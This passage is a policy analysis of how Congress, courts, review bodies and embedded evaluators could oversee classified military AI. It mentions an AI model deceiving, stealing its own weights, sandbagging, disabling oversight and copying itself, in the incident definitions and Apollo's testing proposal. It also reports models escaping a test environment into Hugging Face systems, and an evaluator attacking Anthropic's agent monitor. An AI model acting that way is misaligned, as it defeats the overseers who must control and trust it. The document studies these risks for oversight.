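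A district court ruled for the two dismissed members in 2025. The appeals court then put the case on hold pending a Supreme Court decision on the president's power to fire officials (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeal was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged judges to side with the board.

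Even a full board would be limited by its counterterrorism mandate. It could examine an AI system that searches Americans' data for terrorist links, but probably not one that ranked targets in Iran. Patel thought the board's mission and resources would have to grow a lot before it could oversee national security AI in general.

Most security agencies also have their own civil liberties officers, who can read internal records and report regularly to Congress. They are close to the work, but they answer to the head of the agency they are checking. Patel wrote that these offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. She proposed that Congress set minimum staffing levels for the offices, tie their funding to their agency's AI spending, and let them report directly to congressional committees.

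*Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes repeated personnel cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under its acting head, Bill Pulte. It is unclear how many of the lost jobs involved oversight.

### The October 2024 memorandum no longer applies

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI that required agencies to list their "high-impact" national security AI systems every year. Oversight staff also had to report annually to their agency heads and publish unclassified versions of those reports to the "greatest extent practicable". Patel suggested in 2025 that agencies could also declassify parts of the lists, which would have given the public something like the civilian AI inventories.

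President Trump ended this on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and objects to its "ideological mandates".

The replacement memorandum tells agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It also orders, within 90 days, a classified annex and a new governance policy for national security AI that includes reporting requirements. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether either document exists. The memorandum doesn't require a public version of the policy or of any reports under it. In *White House Publishes National Security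 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism is fair as far as public reporting goes, because the old duty to publish is gone and nothing public has replaced it.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of "full discretion" over its filters, since tightening a filter could count as a material modification. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, which they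 report to two presidential advisers but not to Congress. If suppliers lose control over their safeguards, the cleared overseers matter more.

### What the FY2026 defence act requires

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 contains three provisions that could give overseers better information about AI.

Section 1061 covers waivers of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An earlier act already required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon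 approves or deploys. One gap is that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected.

Section 1533 is broader and gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, which gives members chances to ask about filters and logs. But Congress set no standard that a model must meet, and by 2028 suppliers will have replaced today's models several times.

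A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a separate tool that 40 analysts use to follow individuals would not, even if it ran on the same model. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and the same is probably true of the most sensitive uses.

Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track the "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability" and other qualities of its AI, according to Lawfare. This could create the kind of internal record an inspector general needs, but its value depends on what the agencies choose to measure. For example, a log of how often a model answers accurately would not show whom the analysts asked about.

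The act also creates a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, with a report due to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deadline for setting up the committee was 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by the end of June. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so it may well exist, but outsiders can't confirm that.

### The FY2027 proposals and the meaning of "incident"

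The next defence act was still unfinished in early December. MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved its version in June by 44 votes to 12. The full House had passed a bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that they had not resolved all their differences.

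The most relevant House proposal is an incident-reporting programme in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May. It would require prompt reports to a designated Pentagon official whenever an AI system causes unintended harm, seriously degrades a mission, operates outside "approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", or nearly causes significant harm. The official would need timely access to relevant logs. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031 giving the number of incidents, main trends and corrective action taken.

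The same text would require the Pentagon to update its rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That wording would cover software that ranks targets for an officer, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, goes further. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* defines a "covered incident" as any of seven things:

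- theft of a model's weights, or attempts at it, including by the model itself;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information about a model;
- a compromise of the software, hardware or data used to build or run it;
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of its data, instructions, safety filters or monitoring;
- discovery of a serious vulnerability or a failure of access controls;
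- seriously concerning behaviour that the supplier had not already disclosed, such as deception or evading safeguards;
- anything else that the defence secretary decides needs timely notice.

A supplier would have 72 hours to report any of the first four, and seven days to report either of the next two. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress could therefore hear of a stolen model within ten days of the supplier discovering the theft, and of deceptive behaviour within 14 days of its discovery.

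Most of this concerns attacks on the model or misbehaviour by it. Red lines are mainly about what people do with a model that works properly, and neither definition handles that well:

| Event | House programme | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a system it was told to leave alone | Yes | Yes, if the supplier had not disclosed such behaviour |
| A hacker switches off a safety filter | Probably | Yes |
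| The Pentagon itself loosens a filter | Probably not | No, because the change is authorised |
| An analyst uses a working model to track protesters | Arguably, if its approval sets legal limits | No, unless the secretary decides otherwise |

The reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael. The bill names six other government recipients. The inspector general isn't one of them, though the secretary could add that office.

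Other sections of Gillibrand's bill deal with misuse. They would ban the Pentagon from using AI on information about Americans in the United States to track their movements, map their contacts, assign them risk scores or build files on them. Exceptions include a specific and credible threat to a military base. The ban would apply to purchased data and to a single search, so it would close most of the gaps that Brad Carson found in OpenAI's contract. But it depends on the purpose of a search, which leaves some room to argue that Americans appeared in the results by accident.

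A senior official would have to approve deployment in writing for high-risk uses, including domestic analysis of individuals and support for lethal targeting. Before approving, the official would have to ensure that the system keeps logs good enough for oversight and investigations. That could be the bill's most useful requirement, because every cleared overseer depends on such records. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire with the current Congress in January unless members pass it or add its contents to the defence act.

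### Deeks's proposals and Patel's objections

Ashley Deeks, who coined the phrase "double black box", argues in Just Security that Congress should pass a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law on covert action. That law requires the president to approve a secret operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees, normally before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders. An AI version might require similar approval and notice before the military first uses a model to recommend targets.

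If Congress can't agree on a full statute, Deeks would settle for reporting duties. Existing examples include reports on offensive cyber operations, annual reports on surveillance and the notice a president must give within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. She also proposes a joint House and Senate committee on AI, whose permanent staff would serve as an in-house think tank. In her book, she adds proposals for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control and for an expert board with access to classified information, possibly modelled on the privacy board.

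Patel agrees that reporting would be an improvement, but she objects that these models assume separate, identifiable actions, such as a covert operation. An AI system that supports commanders may run in the background all day, with no obvious moment to notify anyone. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per request, the 20 billion tokens on Maven's peak day would be ten million requests, and no committee could read a notice for each one.

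Congress would have to choose events that people create to trigger notice. Gillibrand's bill uses the Pentagon's first deployment of a category of high-risk AI, and requires notice 15 days before it, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. This answers part of Patel's objection, but a category such as support for lethal targeting is so broad that the Pentagon could later replace the model or change the filters without sending another notice. The House subcommittee wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, so a notice could soon be out of date. Requiring a fresh notice for each new model, loosened filter or new source of personal data would be more useful, and the number of notices would be manageable.

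Patel's second objection is that members of Congress and their staff may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. She asks whether they would need the system's data, an inventory of its outputs, or case studies and simulations of how it works. A joint committee with permanent staff is a reasonable answer, though existing committees rarely like giving up jurisdiction. The objection is stronger for questions that take technical skill to judge, such as whether a model's target recommendations are reliable. Finding out how many searches named an American, and who approved them, mostly requires a lawyer, a database specialist and access to the logs.

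The expert board has a different weakness, which became clear in early 2025. Its members would need protection from dismissal, and the privacy board's case may determine how much protection Congress can give them.

### What the surveillance court has shown

Searches under Section 702, a secret surveillance programme, can already be counted and the totals published. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme's rules every year. The court consists of federal judges, who also review government requests for national security surveillance, usually without an opposing lawyer. Since 2015, the government has had to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and release as much of them as it can.

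An opinion from April 2022, released with redactions in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database that includes Section 702 material. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020 and run a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Readers learned how many searches broke the rules, what kinds of people they affected and why the FBI thought some were justified. The government released these details without naming the people or exposing its foreign targets.

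This is close to what outsiders would want to know about a classified AI model, and a good answer to the claim that any useful report would reveal operations. It also answers Patel's objection about continuous systems, because the database ran continuously too and overseers didn't need notice of each search. The FBI kept records of its searches, Justice Department reviewers checked samples, and the court received the results. The same method would work for AI prompts if someone kept them and recorded who sent each one.

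The court has clear limits as a model. In an October 2011 opinion, Judge John Bates found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and that part of the programme was unconstitutional. He noted that it was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme. The judges had clearances and the power to say no, but for years they had relied on the government's descriptions. A cleared overseer who reads only a supplier's or a unit's account of its filters could make the same mistake. The government also kept the opinion secret until August 2013, after the Snowden leak.

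The court's jurisdiction is also narrow. It doesn't supervise purchases of location data or the choice of military targets. Deeks expects it to ask about the AI behind a surveillance request, including the training data and error rates. Patel is less sure it will, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply those details. She also proposes that the court examine AI during its reviews of Section 702, which covered nearly 300,000 foreign targets in 2024, and that the government review the resulting opinions for release. Congress had a chance to add such rules in 2026, when Section 702 needed an extension. But in June Senate Democrats warned that Pulte's appointment as acting intelligence director could make a deal harder (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*).

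### Review bodies in Canada and the Netherlands

Canada has combined several of these jobs in one body. Its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department. It can see almost everything except cabinet secrets, so it can follow a piece of data from one agency to another, while American inspectors general mostly stay within their own departments. NSIRA publishes an annual report and redacted reviews, but its recommendations aren't binding.

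An early NSIRA review dealt with a problem very similar to the one in OpenAI's contract. NSIRA found a risk that Canada's domestic intelligence service had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches by using publicly available location data without a warrant, and it made the finding public. The US government still hasn't published its legal reasons for buying such data. NSIRA has also begun to review how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI.

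The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, the CTIVD, has examined specific software, and in 2022 it published a report on automated tools that search open and commercial sources. It concluded that these tools gave the services access to far more personal data, some of it leaked, than the law had anticipated, and that the safeguards were too weak. The committee can look directly in the services' computer systems, so it doesn't have to rely on what officials choose to send.

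Both bodies focus on intelligence, so they cover only part of the Pentagon's work. A review of how soldiers use AI to choose targets in combat would probably fall outside their remit. But their work shows that a permanent reviewer with broad access can publish useful findings about data and software without waiting for a leak.

### Lawful channels for whistleblowers

An overseer with all the necessary powers may still not know where to look. Analysts, officers and suppliers' cleared engineers are the most likely to notice when a red line is crossed, and several laws let them report it without going to the press.

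Members of the armed forces can take complaints to an inspector general or a member of Congress, as long as they handle classified details properly. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting intelligence director held it back. It reached Congress only after weeks of public pressure.

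A separate law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain Pentagon officials about lawbreaking or gross mismanagement connected with a contract. The law was written for contracts and grants, so its protection may be less certain for engineers who work under an "other transaction", the flexible type of deal that OpenAI probably has. The House incident programme would add a reporting channel specifically for AI, open to subcontractors at every level, but its ban on retaliation would bind only the Pentagon, not the engineer's own company.

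All these channels work best for illegal conduct. Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer sees analysts use a model to search purchased location data for everyone who visited a mosque, and Pentagon lawyers have approved the search. The engineer may think this crosses the company's red line, but a disagreement with the lawyers' reading of the law may not qualify as a violation of law or an urgent concern. The engineer also can't describe the search to uncleared managers. The safest course would be to report it to the Pentagon's inspector general or to cleared staff on the armed services committees, who could investigate even if the engineer is wrong about the law.

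## Could independent evaluators work inside classified systems?

Independent evaluators could work on a classified network if the Pentagon let them in, but no public document shows that any have tested a supplier's safeguards there. The closest model is the access to internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators in autumn 2026. Those arrangements would have to change a good deal, because the Pentagon controls the networks, the logs and the clearances.

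### What evaluators may do inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but can't veto a report.

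A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work in the company's environment. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some terms of the arrangement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects others.

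| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and the company's safety practices | Six staff; Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
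| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

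OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

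Some of the terms are better than critics suggest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can explain publicly how a redaction, or a refusal to confirm an employee's statement, limits its conclusions.

### What they could see of a classified deployment

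The announced pilots at OpenAI cover training, testing and the company's own use of AI, but not what customers do with the models. Wider access of the same kind might not help, because an evaluator with an employee's access sees only what employees see, and Anthropic's employees could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor. In early 2026, even a METR team with complete access to Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about whether analysts were respecting the red lines. An evaluator at OpenAI might learn more if the company does run the filters, but would need the same clearance as the staff who read the alerts.

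Embedded evaluators could still examine a government variant before delivery. They could send it and the public model the same 1,000 surveillance requests, then publish the difference in refusal rates. They could also check whether the filters the supplier ships can block anything. Neither job necessarily requires a clearance, although a variant trained on the Pentagon's secret data would probably be classified itself. Such testing would be the easiest way to improve the public evidence, and a supplier could offer it without waiting for Congress.

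How much access evaluators need depends on what they are trying to find out. A January 2026 scheme by Charnock and colleagues separates access to the model, information about it, and time. At the lowest of its three levels, evaluators send requests, read the answers and receive minimal information. At the middle level, they get substantial information and see some internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. At the top level, they get comprehensive information and can inspect or retrain the whole model. The time allowed ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

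The scheme was designed for finding dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't suit a check on red lines well. Evaluators would need only the lowest level of access to the model, because they can test a filter by sending it requests. But they would need the highest level of information, including filter settings and staffing. They would also need users' logs, which a test of capabilities doesn't normally involve.

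*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a classified evaluation would need. It covers what evaluators should examine, how they should gather information, when and for how long they should stay, and the rules for access, publication and raising an alarm. It recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Under its proposals, the company would grant any access the evaluators request unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. It could redact sensitive facts but not unwelcome findings, and serious concerns would go to the board and, if that fails, to the government.

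Their evidence that this can work comes from two short engagements. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These engagements suggest that even one outside evaluator can find real faults quickly with good access, but that a team without it may struggle to investigate even a known incident.

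### Clearances, rooms, logs and publication

On a classified network, the organisation under review decides who may review it. An evaluator can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors the application. US clearances normally go only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A rejected applicant has little recourse. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a clearance denial, and courts have mostly kept out of such decisions since. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who enter its offices, but Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI behaves unreasonably, whereas an evaluator whose clearance application stalls may never learn why.

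An ally's official testers aren't guaranteed access either. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it took steps to secure US systems, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

Evaluators would have to work in approved rooms, on the government's machines. They could not bring their own laptops, and an official would have to approve any testing software before they installed it. They could not take logs away, so they would have to search them on the network. An AI model could help, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its own transcripts, but only if it were already installed there. It should come from a different supplier than the model under review, so that no model checks its own work.

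Publishing the findings is the hardest part. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence agree to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. An evaluator who disagreed with a redaction would therefore take a serious personal risk by publishing anyway. Company redactions mainly protect trade secrets, but the Pentagon officials who classify a finding may belong to the organisation it embarrasses.

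Cleared outsiders have done comparable work. JASON, a group made up mostly of academic scientists, has advised the US government on classified questions since 1960, and some of its reports are public. In 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office let its contract with the group lapse, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had to step in. JASON's history suggests that independent experts can handle secrets, though they may not be able to rely on the Pentagon to keep inviting them.

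### Apollo's proposal to use existing defence tests

The Pentagon already tests what it buys, and a new kind of evaluation could build on that testing. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, October 2025), written for Apollo Research, proposed this approach. The White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office and the government's standards bodies to update their guidance on trustworthy AI. Pistillo and Stix wanted the new guidance to turn two of the Pentagon's existing principles into tests.

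The principle of reliability means a model should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behaviour. The principle of governability means its users can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in ways they did not intend. Pistillo and Stix think that "scheming", where a model pursues its own goals while hiding them, threatens both. They list eight behaviours to test for, including lying, sabotage, deliberately underperforming in tests, disabling oversight and copying itself elsewhere. To test governability, evaluators would also attack the controls around the model to see whether a misaligned model could get past them.

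The tests would fit into two stages the Pentagon already uses: developmental testing in a controlled environment and operational testing under realistic conditions. Pistillo and Stix would begin the operational stage with unclassified information and low-stakes tasks, then move gradually to more sensitive work, sending the model back to the controlled environment if it behaved worryingly. Before each test, officials would write down the results they expected, which would make a bad score harder to excuse. Until the new guidance arrived, the Pentagon could put the tests into its prototype agreements and award a production contract only to a supplier whose model passed.

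This plan is practical because it uses an existing budget and staff, although Hegseth had ordered the operational test office cut by about half five months earlier. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that they know of no test that can prove a model reliable, so they compare theirs to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone.

But the plan would do little to test whether a model respects red lines. A model that obeys an analyst's request to help track protesters is reliable and governable in the Pentagon's sense, while one that refuses could look unreliable. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that a government's intelligence work might conflict with the developer's rules for the model. Their list of dangerous behaviours includes "covert whistleblowing", in which a model secretly reports what its users are doing. There are good reasons not to want that from software on a secret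 network, but it means people have to check for violations themselves. To cover red lines, the plan would need to test how the model responds to prohibited requests, as well as testing for scheming.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The following example is invented, but each step uses methods that evaluators or auditors already have. A supplier has delivered a model to an intelligence network, with a filter meant to block requests to track Americans without legal authority. A contract clause lets a cleared team inspect the deployment. The team consists of two AI testers, a database specialist, a security engineer, a former intelligence analyst and a lawyer.

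The team checks whether the deployed system matches the one the supplier declared. Before delivery, the supplier gave the team a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the model's files, the filter's files and the settings. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint. The team recalculates the fingerprints on the network while an administrator watches. The model and filter match, but the settings file doesn't. The filter should block any request with a risk score above 0.7, but someone has raised the threshold to 0.9. The administrator explains that analysts had complained about blocked work.

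Matching files don't prove that the network is actually running them. The team therefore sends 50 fixed prompts to the live system and to a reference copy, and compares the probabilities behind the answers. They agree closely, allowing for small differences between chips. (Attestation could make this step stronger.)

The former analyst writes 200 prohibited requests about fictional Americans and 200 lawful ones that look similar. The team sends them through ordinary user accounts without warning the people who review alerts, then repeats the test on a separate copy of the system set to the declared threshold.

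| Filter threshold | Prohibited requests blocked | Lawful requests blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, as declared | 180 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| 0.9, as deployed | 150 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

The administrator's explanation was honest, since the declared setting blocked 15% of the lawful requests. But the change also let through 30 more prohibited requests, and nobody told the supplier. Each of the 150 blocked requests generated an alert, but reviewers opened only 45 of the alerts within a week.

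To sample the logs, the team first looks for its own 400 test requests and finds 392. The missing eight all came through one old application that doesn't record its traffic properly, so the team knows where the logs have a gap.

The network handled three million requests in the previous three months. Suppose that 140 of them were improper, though nobody knows this yet. A random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 13% chance of containing any of them. The database specialist therefore searches for requests that involve named Americans or purchased personal data. The search returns 20,000 requests, including all 140 improper ones. The team reads a random 1,000 of these, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

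Eighteen of the requests are for an American's movements. The unit produces a legal authorisation for 11 of them and nothing for the other seven. The team read one request in 20, so it estimates that the 20,000 requests include about 140 like these seven, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 290. The lawyer refers the seven to the Pentagon's inspector general, who can question the analysts, and doesn't rule on whether the requests broke the law.

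A secret report goes to the Pentagon's leaders, the inspector general, the armed services committees and the supplier's cleared staff, and the public gets a summary.

| Finding | Secret report | Unclassified summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | File names and fingerprints | The deployed model matched the declared one |
| Filter | Both thresholds and the requests that got through | One setting was weaker than declared; the filter blocked about three quarters of prohibited test requests |
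| Alerts | Reviewers' shifts and workload | Reviewers opened fewer than a third of test alerts within a week |
| Logs | The seven requests, the unit and the faulty application | The team referred some requests to the inspector general; the logs were about 98% complete |

The Pentagon's security reviewers may argue that "three quarters" reveals too much to an adversary. The contract clause could give them 30 days to remove specific facts, while letting the team state how many passages were removed and whether the removals affected its conclusions. Without a deadline, a long review could make the summary useless. METR has had a similar right to disclose redactions at Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable when a filter has a known hole, as long as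 the delay has a fixed limit.

Even this evaluation would have limits. A secret legal opinion might authorise all seven requests. If so, the summary should at least disclose that the Pentagon relied on an unpublished interpretation. The results would also cover only one network for three months, and the administrator could raise the threshold again after the team left. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason.

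### Government testers and the SAFE AI Act

Government specialists already do some classified testing of commercial models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a classified environment in 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency then used its classified knowledge to give Anthropic a list of warning signs that engineers without security clearances could read. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and reported in 2025 that it separated dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. However, the agency was testing what the public might learn from Claude and did not examine how officials were using it.

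The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's main tester of commercial models. When the department reorganised the centre in June 2025, it put it in charge of leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It is unclear how much testing the centre does on classified networks, or whether it has ever examined a government variant in use.

The public also has little information about the wider federal testing programme. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models by its 1 August deadline, but refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026)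 wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers classified deployments.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A company could not send these evaluators away, and they could get clearances more easily than a nonprofit's staff. But they would work at the company, where they may not be able to see the Pentagon's prompts. It is unclear whether they would have access to a model once it is on a classified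 network.

They would also work for the same executive branch that uses the models. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which appears to have a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact with the White House is a serious weakness in a check on the government's own conduct, though it might simply speed up decisions. An evaluator who reported to Congress or an inspector general would be more credible.

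### Independence, cost and delay

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire is said to have declined.

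METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which partly answers Gyges. Social ties to a supplier would also matter less on a classified network, where the main question is how the Pentagon behaves. The risk of capture would come from the Pentagon, because most cleared AI specialists work for the government or its contractors, and an evaluator who wanted to keep a clearance or win the next contract would have a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce this pressure by funding the evaluators directly for a fixed term and requiring the Pentagon to explain any refused or revoked clearance to the armed services committees.

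Secrecy also forces everyone else to trust the evaluators' judgement. After METR's November assessment, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a legislature can't check an evaluation of a private company, the public is unlikely to be able to check one of an intelligence network. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks safety standards can't develop if they depend on opaque judgement, especially when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI.

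Cotra's objection is strong for forecasts of that kind but weaker for the example above. Whether a threshold was 0.7 or 0.9 is a factual question, and a second cleared team could repeat the measurement. A short public summary is more useful when the evaluation behind it depends less on expert opinion.

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money covers far more than one deployment. If a cleared evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including secure office space, a team of six costs $3 million a year, or 1.5% of the $200 million ceiling on each supplier's 2025 prototype deal. People who have both a clearance and experience testing frontier models are scarcer than funding.

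Delay is a fair concern if the evaluation has to finish before the Pentagon can use a model. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, while a House subcommittee wants new models on military networks within 30 days of their public release. But a team that already has clearances can inspect a system while analysts use it, as in the example. Its 400 test requests would be a tiny fraction of the network's traffic, and it could search a copy of the logs. Allowing evaluators to report problems but not switch anything off would address most of the Pentagon's worry about losing a model during an operation, although misuse could continue until someone acts on the report.

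Giving more people access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near-misses. A classified evaluation would avoid much of this danger by keeping all the data on government machines, but a cleared insider could still leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did when he was a contractor.

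### Who may talk to the evaluators?

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

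Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. The rules OpenAI announced in November don't remove that worry. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, although Apollo can ask to speak to more people.

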